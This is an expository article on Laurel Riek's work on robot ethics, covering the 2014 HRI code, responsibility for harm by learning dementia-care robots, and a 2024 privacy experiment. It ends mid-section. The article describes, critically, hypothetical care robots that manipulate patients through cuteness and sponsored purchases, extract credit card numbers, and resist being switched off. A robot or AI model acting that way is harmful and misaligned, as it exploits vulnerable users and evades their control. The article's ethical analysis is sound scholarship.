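# Laurel Riek on accountability, regulation and the harms of deployed robots

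## The 2014 code of ethics for people who build and sell robots

Laurel Riek is a roboticist at the University of California San Diego who builds robots for hospitals, rehabilitation and home health care. Since 2014, Riek has also written with philosophers, lawyers and other engineers about who should be accountable for the harm such robots do. The two lines of work are closely related, because anyone who puts a robot in a room with a stroke patient has to decide what it may record, how the patient can stop it, and what happens to the patient after it leaves.

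According to UC San Diego's *Faculty Profiles*, Riek has a degree in logic and computation from Carnegie Mellon and a doctorate in computer science from Cambridge, and worked from 2000 to 2008 as an engineer and roboticist at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Riek held a chair at the University of Notre Dame from 2011 to 2016 and now directs UC San Diego's Healthcare Robotics Lab, with a joint appointment in emergency medicine.

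Riek's field, human-robot interaction (HRI), studies and designs robots that work close to people. Riek (2015), in *Robotics Technology in Mental Health Care*, wrote that the field emerged in the previous decade, when roboticists began to turn from the link between perception and action to the problems of dealing with real people in real places. The robots in that chapter include Paro, a robotic seal that care-home residents stroke and hold; a robotic weight-loss coach; and a humanoid that Riek's group animated with the facial movements of a person with cerebral palsy to train clinicians.

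Riek and the Notre Dame philosopher Don Howard addressed harm from robots in *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014). They presented it on 4 April 2014 at We Robot, a yearly conference on robotics law and policy, on a panel about robots and social justice. Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr founded the conference to get lawyers and engineers thinking early about the conflicts that robots would cause, according to netwars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). It first met in Miami in 2012, and the 2014 meeting was its third.

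Riek and Howard defined a robot as an embodied system that can physically change the world, with parts that move either the robot itself or the objects around it. Their code therefore covers bathing robots and self-driving cars but not stock-trading programs, however much damage they do. They deliberately left out science-fiction scenarios because they thought talk of Terminators drew attention away from duller and more important problems in everyday HRI work. They also postponed the questions of how to program ethics into machines and how people ought to treat robots.

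### The gap between research and sale

A university researcher in the United States who wants to test a robot on people normally goes first to an institutional review board, a committee that vets studies for risks to participants. Riek and Howard thought this protection incomplete, because even a thorough review does not guarantee that the researcher knows of every relevant consideration. They were more worried about robots developed outside universities, and wrote that most consumer robots developed by companies in the United States needed little or no ethical oversight before sale. They stated this as fact and gave no figures.

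Illah Nourbakhsh had already called on roboticists to write a code of ethics, and Ingram and colleagues had proposed a general one for robotics engineers in 2010. Riek and Howard wanted a code that dealt only with robots that work among people but applied to more professions. Their term "HRI practitioner" covers researchers, designers, engineers, product managers and marketers in industry, universities or government. A code for researchers alone would not have filled the gap they had identified, because researchers already had review boards. Managers decide when to discontinue a product, and marketers shape what buyers believe it can do. Either can hurt someone even when no engineer has made a mistake.

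The authors hoped that professional associations would endorse the code and thereby encourage "at least a minimum of attention to ethical issues".

### The principle of respect and the fifteen duties

The code places one general principle, called the prime directive, above its specific rules. Under it, all HRI research, development and marketing should respect human persons, including their autonomy and bodily and mental integrity, and should give people every right and protection they would ordinarily have in dealing with another human. A robot should behave at least as respectfully as a human in its place, "to the extent feasible".

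The paper illustrates the principle with two comparisons between robots and human carers. Care facilities train human carers in how to touch patients, so a robot that lifts people out of bed also needs a protocol for touching. A decent carer would not film a patient in the bath, so the designers of a bathing robot should consider switching its video off during intimate procedures.

The code then lists fifteen specific principles in four groups. Some are worded more forcefully than others, which affects what the code can do.

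| Group | What practitioners should do | Limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Respect people's emotional needs | None |
| Dignity | Respect the right to privacy | As far as reasonable design objectives allow |
| Dignity | Respect physical and psychological frailty | None |
| Design | Make the robot's programming transparent | "Maximal, reasonable" transparency |
| Design | Make the robot's behavior predictable | "Desirable" only |
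| Design | Follow trustworthy design principles in hardware, software and data processing | None |
| Design | Show users the robot's status in real time | As far as reasonable design objectives allow |
| Design | Fit obvious opt-out mechanisms, or kill switches | As far as reasonable design objectives allow |
| Legal | Obey the laws that protect individuals | None |
| Legal | Make decision paths reconstructible for lawsuits and disputes | None |
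| Legal | Make informed consent possible | As far as reasonable design objectives allow |
| Social | Use hidden human operators with care, and avoid deceiving people about them | An aim |
| Social | Consider people's tendency to grow attached to robots and to see them as human | A duty to consider |
| Social | Use humanlike form and function only where necessary | Reasonable design objectives define the need |
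| Social | Avoid racist, sexist and ableist forms and behavior | None |

The therapy robot is the paper's best case for the duties about emotion and attachment. Practitioners use these robots with autistic children, children who have developmental disabilities, and older adults. Some of these people form strong bonds with the robot. Losing it when the project ends may cancel the benefits of the therapy or leave the person worse off than before it began. Riek and Howard wanted researchers to set out in advance how they would handle the end of the project and the needs it created.

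That remedy appears in their discussion of examples and has no counterpart among the fifteen principles. It also concerns research, but a company that stops supporting a companion robot can cause the same loss, and there is no review board to raise the issue beforehand.

The rule on hidden operators concerns the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a concealed person remotely controls some or all of a robot's behavior, such as what it says, how it gestures and where it drives. Researchers use it to study how people would respond to abilities that robots do not yet have. Robot-assisted therapy also relied on it. In 2015 Riek wrote that most robots in mental health care were either fully controlled by an operator or fully preprogrammed, because safe autonomous behavior around people was still at an early stage.

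A robot controlled by a hidden operator can lead to what Riek and Howard called a Turing deception, in which someone cannot tell, or is wrong about, whether they are dealing with a machine or a person. Participants may feel embarrassed when they learn the truth, and may come away expecting far too much of robots. Riek thought children and people with cognitive impairments were especially open to deception. She and Howard directed practitioners to reporting guidelines that Riek had published in 2012, but did not propose a ban. The guidelines ask what the hidden operator controls, what people learn about it and when, whether they can opt out, and what happens if the link to the operator fails. In Britain, the research funder EPSRC had gone further in 2011 with a rule that users should always be able to "lift the curtain".

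### Principles that bear on accountability

Informed consent is the usual way to divide responsibility in advance. A patient or legal guardian hears the risks and accepts them. Riek and Howard kept this principle but doubted how widely it could apply, because of robots that work as sales agents. A customer who can only get a service by talking to a robot has no real chance to refuse. The robot may also draw out information that the seller then uses, a risk they took from Calo's work on robots and privacy. Riek and Howard concluded that when consent fails, the burden of managing risk shifts from the member of the public to the practitioner.

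Status indicators and kill switches protect people while the robot is running. An indicator shows bystanders what the robot is doing, and an obvious switch lets them stop it. Transparency in the programming helps people who are able to inspect how the system works. The qualification about reasonable design objectives makes sense for kill switches, at least in some cases. A robot holding a patient above a bed should not let go because somebody pressed a button, and a car should not lose power in fast traffic.

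If a lifting robot dropped its patient, a court deciding who was at fault would want to know what the sensors registered, how the software interpreted it, what command went to the motors, and whether a hidden operator was steering. Nobody can recover these facts later unless the robot was designed to preserve them. The code's firmest technical demand is that a robot's decision paths "must be" reconstructible for litigation and dispute resolution. Riek and Howard left out the clause about design objectives here.

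The paper does not specify what to record, how long to keep it or who may read it. If only the manufacturer holds the record, an injured person must ask the likely defendant for the evidence. The duty to keep records can also conflict with the duty to protect privacy, since a recording detailed enough to settle a dispute about a bath would reveal private details of the bath. The paper does not rank the two duties. In 2024, Riek and co-authors studied by experiment how people weigh a care robot's usefulness against their privacy. If a robot learns, even a full log of its inputs and outputs may not explain why it acted as it did. This problem is part of the "responsibility gap" that a 2021 paper on dementia care robots describes.

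Legal compliance looks like the least controversial principle. The code lists the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices; HIPAA, the federal health privacy law; and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The principle adds little as a duty, because these laws already bound the companies that sold consumer robots with little or no ethical review. Its use is probably to remind engineers that a talking toy or a bedside robot may fall under rules written for other products.

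Several of these duties apply at once in the paper's example of a self-driving car. At some point the automated system returns control to the driver. Designers have to choose which situations call for a handoff, whether the system suggests it or insists on it, and how to keep the car under control during the change. They also have to account for drivers getting used to the automation, since a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour may be "asleep at the wheel," in the paper's words, when the car needs a human.

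Riek and Howard drew on the "neglect curve" of Goodrich and colleagues, which plots a robot's effectiveness against how long its operator ignores it. A remotely driven robot can be highly effective but fails almost at once when its operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot has lower potential effectiveness, but neglect doesn't reduce it. Semi-autonomous robots fall between the two and decline gradually, so the operator's attention still matters even though the robot seems to be working well. Riek and Howard advised requiring occasional input from the driver and scheduling practice handoffs, so that the driver's skill does not decay.

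This places much of the responsibility on the designer. A driver who fails to take over in time may simply be careless, or using the system may have made them careless. Only a record of who had control at each moment could help show which. Riek and Howard left open what they considered the harder question, whether a car facing a choice between harms should hand the decision to a human or make it itself.

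### Duties without a sanction

Four of the fifteen principles, on privacy, status indicators, kill switches and informed consent, hold only "to the greatest extent consistent with reasonable design objectives". A fifth permits humanlike features only as far as reasonable design objectives require them. The paper does not define a reasonable objective or name anyone who would judge whether an objective is reasonable. In practice the practitioner sets the objectives, and so has a large say in how far the duty extends. A firm that designs a shop robot to profile customers could argue that privacy must give way to the product's purpose. An association willing to publish cases and opinions could have given "reasonable" a firmer meaning over time, much as courts do with reasonable care.

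The code has no enforcement body, complaints procedure or penalties. An association can expel a member, but a marketer or product manager needs no license from a robotics society and may never have joined one. Riek and Howard most wanted to reach practitioners outside research, who had the least to lose by ignoring the code. They described their principles as a preliminary sketch and did not claim that a code could replace regulation.

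Riek and Howard wanted the work on ethics to begin among practitioners because ethical problems are easier to fix before a design is settled, and the people present at that stage are engineers and managers. They also thought that if ethics were left to outside specialists, practitioners would come to see it as a separate trade, or as a set of permissions that ethicists hand down to scientists. This is a notable position for a paper with a philosopher as co-author. They still expected the public and professional ethicists to contribute. They added that responsible practice would serve the profession's own interests by helping the public to accept robots.

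The argument about timing is strong. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2017) gives an example of what happens otherwise, citing Teslas that were already on the road without any ethical provision for critical situations. The argument from self-interest is weaker. It gives a company reason to prevent harms that are visible and reduce sales, as an injury might, but little reason to worry about the sales robot that quietly collects information, since the customer may never notice and the seller gains. So the reply explains who should look for problems first, but not what happens when a company finds one and ships the robot anyway.

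Critics within the field have doubted codes of this kind more generally. Williams and Wen (2021), in *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI*, called professional society codes "ineffective". Their example was the code of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, which tells members to avoid harm, while AI conferences go on publishing new surveillance technologies every year. They also objected that such codes tell engineers what to avoid and give no guidance on building anything better. (The 2025 paper on automation at work that Riek co-wrote includes a similar remark, that critics have called ethical AI principles useless.)

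To show what the field's habits produce, Williams and Wen examined the seventeen research papers at a 2020 symposium on AI and HRI. Only four named a specific group of people that the work was meant to help. Riek was an author of one of the four, which was about support for clinicians who treat stroke patients. The sample is small, and Williams and Wen classified the papers themselves, by their own account subjectively, so the result is weak evidence about HRI as a whole. Their remedy, a research culture that rewards socially useful work, is similar to the "culture of ethical awareness" that Riek and Howard had wanted, but the two pairs disagree about whether a written code helps to create one.

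### What became of the code

In June 2014 the robotics site Robohub published an interview about the code, *A Code of Ethics for HRI Practitioners with Laurel Riek* (Moon, 2014). Moon introduced it as covering the authors' motives, the contents of the code and their plans for it. Riek's 2015 chapter on mental health care reprinted the code's principles and extended the word "practitioners" to healthcare workers who use robots with patients.

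The most serious attempt to make the code a collective effort was a workshop in Portland, Oregon, on 2 March 2015, at the field's main conference. Riek and Howard organized it with AJung Moon, who had conducted the interview, and two law professors, Calo and Woodrow Hartzog. The five published a two-page abstract, *The Emerging Policy and Ethics of Human Robot Interaction* (2015). The call for papers, in Open Roboethics' *Submissions*, favored work on guidelines for practitioners and policy makers over work on ethics programmed into robots. Its suggested topics went well beyond the code and included liability for teams of humans and robots, the role of regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, and how scientists might work with those regulators. Hartzog chaired a panel on the form of robots, Riek one on healthcare, and Calo one on autonomy.

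Open Roboethics' *Program* set aside the last ninety minutes of the workshop for all participants to begin a "working consensus document", with a common vocabulary and baseline approaches to policy and ethical problems. The workshop produced two glossaries, one of legal terms and one of robotics terms, but Open Roboethics' page of the workshop's results lists the consensus document only as "forthcoming".

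Riek and Howard's paper has 2,647 downloads on SSRN, a repository for research papers, and a 2021 workshop recommended it in its list of *Readings & resources*. Wullenkord and Eyssel (2020), in *Societal and Ethical Issues in HRI*, called the code's fifteen principles "an important guiding framework" for assistive technology. They put all fifteen under the heading of human dignity, which covers only the first three in the original, and their summary omits the principle about reconstructing decisions for litigation. Riek and Howard had asked for a professional association to endorse the code, but no such endorsement is known, nor is any company known to have adopted it.

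Reports on practice since then are not encouraging, although none measures the effect of this code. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (Rosén, Billing and Lindblom, 2021) cited earlier work showing that HRI researchers underreport their ethical conduct. According to *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), researchers often struggle to build ethics into their designs because they lack expertise and suitable tools.

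Riek's guidelines on reporting Wizard of Oz studies have had more practical use than the code. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) includes them among its resources for junior researchers. The guidelines ask for less than the code does and apply only to people who publish research. But a journal's reviewers can send back a paper that fails to explain what the hidden operator controlled, and nobody has comparable power over a robot company's marketing department.

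## The 2021 paper on who is responsible when a dementia care robot causes harm

Seven years after the code of ethics, Riek and four colleagues at UC San Diego considered robots that keep changing their behavior in response to the people around them. In *Somebody That I Used to Know*, written for We Robot, Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) asked what could go wrong when a robot adapts to one person with dementia, and who should be responsible for any resulting harm.

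About 50 million people worldwide have dementia, an irreversible decline in thinking, behavior or the ability to function. Families provide much of their care. The paper counted more than 16 million informal caregivers in the United States and described the typical one as overburdened, stressed and often unwell.

They discussed three robots. JESSIE, a tabletop robot from Riek's lab, teaches people with mild impairment or early dementia strategies for coping with daily life. It is a cognitively assistive robot, meaning one that delivers mental training, reminders or similar support. Spoonbot, from the same lab, resembles a radio and encourages people with late-stage dementia to eat, using music and movements for them to copy. The third is Paro, a robotic seal. The authors cited studies in which it reduced stress, anxiety and pain, and others that linked it to irritability and hallucinations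 in people with severe dementia.

### How the robots learn, and why dementia gets in the way

Personalization means that a robot adapts over time to one person's abilities, preferences and goals. This can range from simply using someone's name to changing the difficulty of a memory game. In a 2009 study by Tapus and colleagues, which the paper cites, people with dementia performed better at a game and enjoyed it more when the robot matched the difficulty to their performance.

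The software first has to work out what the person likes. It might record which songs they enjoyed and look for similar ones. The robot then adjusts its behavior to match those preferences. One of the most common methods is reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, scores the results and comes to favor the actions that scored well. A robot can also learn by observing an expert, such as a therapist, and inferring the expert's goals.

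These methods have worked in stroke rehabilitation and in teaching social skills to children. Kubota and colleagues thought most of them unsuitable for long-term use in dementia, because most assume that people's abilities and preferences stay the same. Many people with dementia become more confused and agitated late in the day, which clinicians call sundowning, so what the robot learned in the morning may be wrong by evening. The disease also progresses, and spoken reminders that used to work stop helping.

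A new robot has no information about its user, which engineers call the cold start problem. The usual solution is trial and error. With a music service, this means a few bad songs, but before a robot has learned anything, it may cause real distress to someone who can't tolerate much noise. Learning from an expert would avoid some of this, but in dementia care the experts are caregivers and clinicians who have little time to train a robot.

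### What can go wrong

The authors named four risks: unsafe care, loss of autonomy, social isolation, and exploitation through dark patterns, which are designs that trick users into acting against their own interest.

Care becomes unsafe when the robot fails to adapt or adapts in the wrong way. The paper's most concrete evidence concerns a facial analysis program that was fairly accurate on older adults without dementia but significantly less accurate on people with it. A robot that relied on such software to detect agitation might alert the caregiver only after somebody was hurt, or raise so many false alarms that the caregiver stopped reacting. Caregivers could check the robot's output, but that would add to the workload the robot was meant to reduce.

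A caregiver provided the example for autonomy. A woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer felt ill and wanted to eat only popsicles, more than ten a day. She enjoyed them, but they upset her stomach and were bad for her blood sugar. Caregivers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her, so they did not have to.

The authors took the story from an earlier project of Riek's lab, which Moharana, Panduro and colleagues described in *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*. The team spent six months with dementia support groups and held design workshops with thirteen family caregivers, aged 62 to 85, and three nursing students. The robot that says no is therefore a response to the caregivers' exhaustion. The people with dementia whom it would refuse did not take part in the workshops and were not asked about it.

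The robot could do whatever the woman asks. Kubota and colleagues rejected full user control as infeasible and potentially harmful, because dementia can impair judgment and a robot that must wait for permission cannot step in when someone climbs on an unsteady chair. The robot could instead refuse or restrain her, which the ethicists Sharkey and Sharkey had warned could be "a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". Or it could explain the problem, offer something else or change the subject. A personalized robot might be good at this, since it would know what else she likes. Kubota and colleagues acknowledged that distraction still restricts her autonomy, and they left open which behavior is right. They expected people to want a robot, like a human caregiver, to put health and safety first.

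A robot that is too agreeable could isolate the person it cares for. If it learns someone's tastes well enough, that person may prefer it to human company and suffer when it goes. Caregivers who trust it may also leave the person alone with it for longer. The support for this is weaker, since much of it comes from a review of ethical arguments and not from measurements of how often people with dementia see their families. The authors also noted that a badly personalized robot can isolate people by lowering their confidence until they withdraw.

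Better engineering would make unsafe care less common. It would reduce the other risks less and might increase them, because the information that helps a robot care for its user also helps it influence her decisions, replace her relatives' company and sell her things. Such a robot can cause harm while working as designed, so there may be no malfunction to investigate.

### The responsibility gap and responsible robotics

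Kubota and colleagues thought it was clear who was at fault when older machines caused harm, because either an operator had made a mistake or a manufacturer had supplied defective hardware. But a personalized robot has to learn behavior that no programmer specified, and when that behavior causes harm, nobody in the house could have predicted it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this difficulty the responsibility gap in 2004.

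The authors then reviewed other writers' views on who is responsible. Some would hold the robot responsible, while others reply that responsibility is meaningless for a machine that cannot understand consequences. Another group would hold manufacturers responsible, including researchers, developers and designers, because they have a professional duty to follow proper procedures before a robot reaches its users. Others blame users, who supervise the robot and supply the behavior it learns from. Kubota and colleagues reported most of these views without taking sides, but they called blaming users "antiquated".

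Riek and her co-authors connected the question of who is responsible with the moral crumple zone. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analyzed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with the media coverage of those accidents, and found that blame could fall on a human who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. With a dementia care robot, the nearest human is usually a caregiver.

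Kubota and colleagues wrote that it was "imperative" for the field to protect users from misplaced blame for what they could not control. They were more guarded about who should take the blame, and mostly described where the field was heading. They reported "an increasing emphasis" on responsible robotics, the position that researchers and developers must answer for their robots and that their organizations must assign people to resolve the ethical issues. They took this position from the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe and did not defend it against the alternatives, but they plainly favored it. They offered it as the way to avoid crumple zones, and in discussing dark patterns they wanted to "hold technology creators accountable".

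It seems odd for the paper to make developers responsible if nobody, including the programmers, is clearly responsible for what a learning robot does. The two claims are compatible if responsible robotics is mainly about duties before any harm occurs, such as looking for problems and fixing them, and the responsibility gap concerns blame afterwards. Van Wynsberghe and Sharkey deny that a robot can be responsible for a mishap, and attach responsibility to choices about design, development and implementation. A developer can be responsible for such a choice without having foreseen the robot's particular action.

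### An injury in the kitchen

To show how learning from several people complicates blame, the authors imagined a robot that learns from a patient who enjoys baking, a caregiver who does not want her to use the oven, and a clinician who suggests avoiding desserts. Their example stops there, but suppose the patient is restless one afternoon and the robot, having learned that baking cheers her up, suggests that she make bread. Bread is not a dessert, so the suggestion fits both her tastes and the clinician's advice. She turns on the oven and burns her hand.

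Blaming the robot achieves nothing, since it cannot justify its actions or pay for treatment. The patient did what the robot in her home encouraged her to do, and she has the robot because her judgment is impaired. The clinician gave advice about food and had no reason to think about burns. The caregiver is the easiest person to blame because she knew about the oven and left the room, but she had given the right instruction and left because the robot was there to keep the patient occupied.

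On these facts, the developer bears most of the responsibility. It chose to have the software weigh a caregiver's prohibition against other people's wishes, when the software could have treated the prohibition as a limit that learning could not override. Nobody at the company wrote a rule telling the robot to suggest bread, but disagreement between patients, relatives and clinicians is an ordinary part of dementia care, so the developer could have foreseen the conflict without predicting that particular suggestion.

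The caregiver would share the fault if the robot had asked her to confirm the ban on the oven and she had carelessly lifted it. A clinic would also share the fault if it had given a robot meant for early dementia to someone in a late stage. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the kind of record that the 2014 code called for, covering the instructions and how the software ranked them.

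Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, also thought that philosophers had exaggerated the gap. Unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a random process is responsible for the harm it does. Nyholm argued that self-driving cars and military robots do not act independently, because they pursue goals that humans set, under human supervision. Nyholm compared them to a child whom an adult takes along to rob a bank. The child may hold the gun and do most of the work, but the adult is responsible. For any such machine, Nyholm would ask who supervises it, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works.

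In the kitchen, these questions have different answers. The caregiver supervises the robot and can switch it off, while the company understands it and can update it. The robot follows the preferences of three people who disagree. Nyholm conceded that cases involving both an owner and a manufacturer are very difficult, and did not try to settle them. Nyholm also accepted that a person who actively supervises a self-driving car is responsible for it. Tesla took the same position after a fatal crash in 2016. Applying that view unchanged to dementia care would put an exhausted spouse in the crumple zone. Supervision should count for less in assigning responsibility when the supervisor has little training and no realistic chance to step in.

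In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) argue that responsibility for harm caused by an autonomous robot should be settled before anyone switches it on. Under their "blank check" proposal, the person who activates the robot agrees publicly to answer for whatever it does, including things that person could not foresee. They think this is fairer than looking for someone to blame afterwards, because the person volunteers, and that it would deter people from activating dangerous robots. The philosopher Kiener objects that nobody can fittingly blame a faultless person, whatever that person has declared. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the robot could not have acted without the declaration, so the person who made it is at least indirectly at fault.

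The reply is somewhat persuasive for automated warfare, where they first made the proposal in 2015. In a home, the person who presses the button may be a relative who has no other help and so can hardly agree voluntarily, or a patient who does not understand what they are agreeing to. The proposal would work better if an executive of the company or hospital had to sign. The 2015 version specified someone "of sufficiently high military or political standing", and an executive is the nearest civilian equivalent.

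### Consent, policy and the law

Consent is a problem in dementia care even when nobody uses it to assign blame, because dementia can take away the understanding that informed consent requires. Kubota and colleagues described three routes: direct consent from someone who still has the capacity, an advance directive that the person writes before losing it, and proxy consent from someone such as a spouse or child. They cited a recommendation to combine the three. They found no standard procedure across institutions or countries, and no clear answer about who should give consent.

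For robots that learn, they reported a recommendation of "ongoing consent". The robot asks for consent again at intervals, explains itself in a way that suits the person's stage of dementia, and treats signs of distress as withdrawal of consent. This suits a robot that changes, because someone who agreed to it in March has not agreed to everything it has learned by October. Recognizing distress is the weak point, because a robot that detects it from faces would depend on the kind of software they had reported to be less accurate for people with dementia. Someone, probably the caregiver, would have to watch for distress.

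The authors ended with four policy concepts for designers and lawmakers. Developers should involve patients, caregivers and clinicians throughout the design. They should make robots affordable, for instance through open-source software, rental schemes or sales to health systems instead of families. Caregivers and clinicians should learn how to use the robots and what the risks are, preferably in person, with a manual to consult later. Finally, robots should support the agency of people with dementia, for example by offering them a choice of activities. These concepts would not determine who pays for the burned hand. The advice on education could work against the authors' wish to protect users, since a company can more easily blame a caregiver who was trained and given a manual.

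Legislators have since dealt with some of these questions. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for injuries that defective products cause, and it counts software as a product. Manufacturers that design a product able to develop unexpected behavior are liable for the harm that behavior causes. Courts must consider the specific needs of the intended users, and a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, an injured person need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, though the manufacturer may rebut the resulting presumption. A third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the injured person's own fault can. Manufacturers also have a defense if the state of scientific knowledge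 did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes it. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, as corrected by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), and the 1985 directive continues to govern older robots. In the United States, product liability is mainly a matter of state law. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It neither settles whether software is a product nor introduces liability without fault. Defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability and, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, raise the comparative fault of other people. A company sued in California over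 the burned hand could therefore still try to blame the caregiver.

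## Surveillance and privacy in care robots, and the 2024 experiment

A robot that adapts to someone with dementia has to record a great deal about them, such as which songs calm them and how much their memory has declined. Kubota and colleagues warned in 2021 that developers often collect such data over long periods, combine it with data from other sources, and pass it to other machine-learning systems that predict how the person will behave. These systems may discriminate by proxy, for instance by treating someone worse because of a habit linked to a disability. The person may not know that these other systems exist, in which case they cannot have consented to them.

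The authors thought that collecting personal data was a worse problem with robots than with websites, because robots have bodies. People tend to engage more with a physically present machine and to trust it more. In research they cited, a robot's apparent trustworthiness influenced whether people intended to buy it, and its appearance could make it seem more authoritative. They also cited a prediction that robots would market products to their users using far more intimate data than any website can gather.

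### Who watches the patient

Some families already use cameras to check whether a relative with dementia has fallen or wandered off, and wearable devices can track sleep. Kubota and colleagues wrote that the cameras can infringe on the patient's privacy, and that carers often put preventing harm ahead of privacy.

A robot could extend this surveillance without anyone deciding that it should. The authors expected that a robot might begin by giving one-to-one mental training and later, as the disease advanced, observe the patient and share information with the caregiver. They also suggested, as a benefit, that its long record of a patient's choices could help clinicians assess the patient's competence. This could be a benefit, but a woman who played memory games with the robot in the early stages would have supplied evidence for a later judgment about whether she could run her own affairs,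 and someone would need to explain that to her before the first game.

The authors used three terms from Woodrow Hartzog, one of the law professors who organized the 2015 workshop with Riek, to describe where such data might lead. A "Spybot" gathers personal information, which can make a "Scambot" better at deceiving people and a "Nudgebot" better at manipulating them, and one machine could be all three.

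Their example was a robot that looks or sounds like a relative or a clinician. A patient might cooperate with it more readily and tell it more. Some caregivers liked this idea and imagined using a familiar face or voice to persuade someone to go back to bed or take their medication. The resemblance would also help someone trying to get the patient's bank details.

### Cuteness and the sponsored meal kit

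Designers of social media have long used dark patterns to keep people on a platform or get them to share information. Kubota and colleagues described dark patterns in robots as largely unexplored. They cited Lacey and colleagues, who had argued that a robot's cuteness can be a deceptive way to gather information, because people grow fond of cute devices. They also quoted the company Blue Frog, which asked in its marketing for the companion robot Buddy how anyone could resist its cuteness. A patient who is fond of a robot may tell it secrets or give it access to private accounts. The developer could also make the robot hard to switch off, and the patient and an elderly caregiver might not know how to get around that.

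The paper illustrates the risk with a drawing in which a robot asks a person with dementia to buy a meal kit that its company sponsors, and then asks for their credit card information. The person answers "Of course!" and reads out the number.

The robot in the drawing mentions the sponsorship openly. This disclosure would help considerably to protect a shopper without dementia, who could take it as a warning and refuse. The patient may not understand what sponsorship implies, or may forget it before the robot asks for the card. The robot may also have information that the patient skipped lunch and likes the dish in the kit. It may have been reminding them about meals for months, and an advertisement presented as another reminder is hard to recognize. A designer could prevent the sale by keeping payments out of the robot's conversation, or by sending each purchase to a relative for approval,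 though this would also let the relative see more of the patient's life.

The authors offered no case of a care robot that had done anything like this. They wrote that it was "not a stretch to imagine" one, by analogy with social media companies that put advertising revenue ahead of their users' well-being. Buddy's slogan shows that a company saw cuteness as a selling point, but it does not show that the company exploited anybody. The argument is strongest on motive, since a company that sells a robot cheaply and earns its money from sponsors would have the same incentives as a social media platform.

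### Four kinds of privacy

Riek returned to the subject with a psychologist, an animator and another computer scientist. Jayaraman, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy and utility perceptions of social robots in healthcare*, used a division of privacy into four kinds, which they took from earlier work by Lutz and colleagues:

- Informational privacy concerns personal information, such as a diagnosis.
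- Social privacy concerns what other people learn or witness.
- Psychological privacy concerns thoughts and values.
- Physical privacy concerns the boundaries of a person's body and space.

Most privacy law and engineering deals with information. The authors thought this was not enough for robots, which have bodies and take part in social life. A robot that rolls into the bathroom while someone is undressed invades their physical privacy, even if its camera is off and it stores nothing. Encrypting a patient's file does not keep it private if the robot reads it aloud in front of a neighbor.

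People also accept some loss of privacy in return for something useful, which researchers call the privacy-utility trade-off. Earlier studies had found that people intended to use social robots despite worrying about privacy. Jayaraman and colleagues asked whether this trade-off depended on how humanlike the robot was and whether it was in a hospital or a home.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited 239 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants were 18 to 83 years old, with an average age of 37, and received $4 for about twelve minutes. They were asked to imagine that they had recently had a stroke. The researchers chose this scenario because the same stroke patient might plausibly meet robots at check-in, on the ward and during recovery at home.

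Each participant watched three short animations, in random order, drawn from the patient's point of view. In the first, a robot in a hospital waiting room asks about symptoms, then turns toward the next patient, perhaps with the words about loss of bladder control still on its screen. In the second, a robot is helping a patient walk in a hospital room when the patient starts to fall. In the third, a robot has been helping a patient with rehabilitation at home, and the patient has confided an embarrassing experience to it. A friend then comes to visit. Each animation stops before showing what the robot does.

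Each participant saw the same robot in all three scenes. It was Moro, a machine with arms; Pepper, a humanoid with a plainly mechanical body; or Geminoid, which is built to look like a person. In a database of robots' appearance, they score about 15, 42 and 93 out of 100 for human likeness. The animator left out obvious signs of gender so that they would not affect the answers.

After each scene, participants used five-point scales to rate their trust in the robot, their worry about physical privacy (for example, that it would snoop through their belongings), their overall concern, and their willingness to give it health information. To measure the trade-off, they also answered questions on a fifth scale about whether the robot could still be useful, be beneficial or fulfill a need if it left the screen uncleared, failed to catch the patient, or told the friend.

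| Average score, from 1 to 5 | Waiting room | Patient room | Home | Effect of the scene (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 3.53 | 3.25 | 3.65 | 0.032 |
| Physical privacy concern | 2.10 | 2.03 | 2.34 | 0.019 |
| Overall concern | 2.65 | 2.81 | 2.69 | 0.004 |
| Willingness to disclose health information | 3.11 | 3.17 | 2.69 | 0.05 |
| Usefulness despite the failure | 2.65 | 2.43 | 3.14 | 0.06 |

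The last column gives eta squared, the share of the variation in a score associated with the scene. The scene had a statistically significant effect on all five measures, while the robot's human likeness had no significant effect on any, alone or in combination with the scene. Jayaraman and colleagues concluded that task and setting mattered more than appearance, and that designers of home robots might face the hardest trade-offs.

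The effects are small, however. The scene accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in judgments of usefulness and less than half a percent in overall concern. Most of the rest comes from differences between people and from noise.

### Whether the home is the hardest setting

The averages fit the paper's conclusion about homes quite well. Participants considered the robot most useful at home and trusted it most there, but they also worried most about physical privacy and were least willing to tell it about their health. This combination is awkward for designers because a rehabilitation robot needs health information to do its job.

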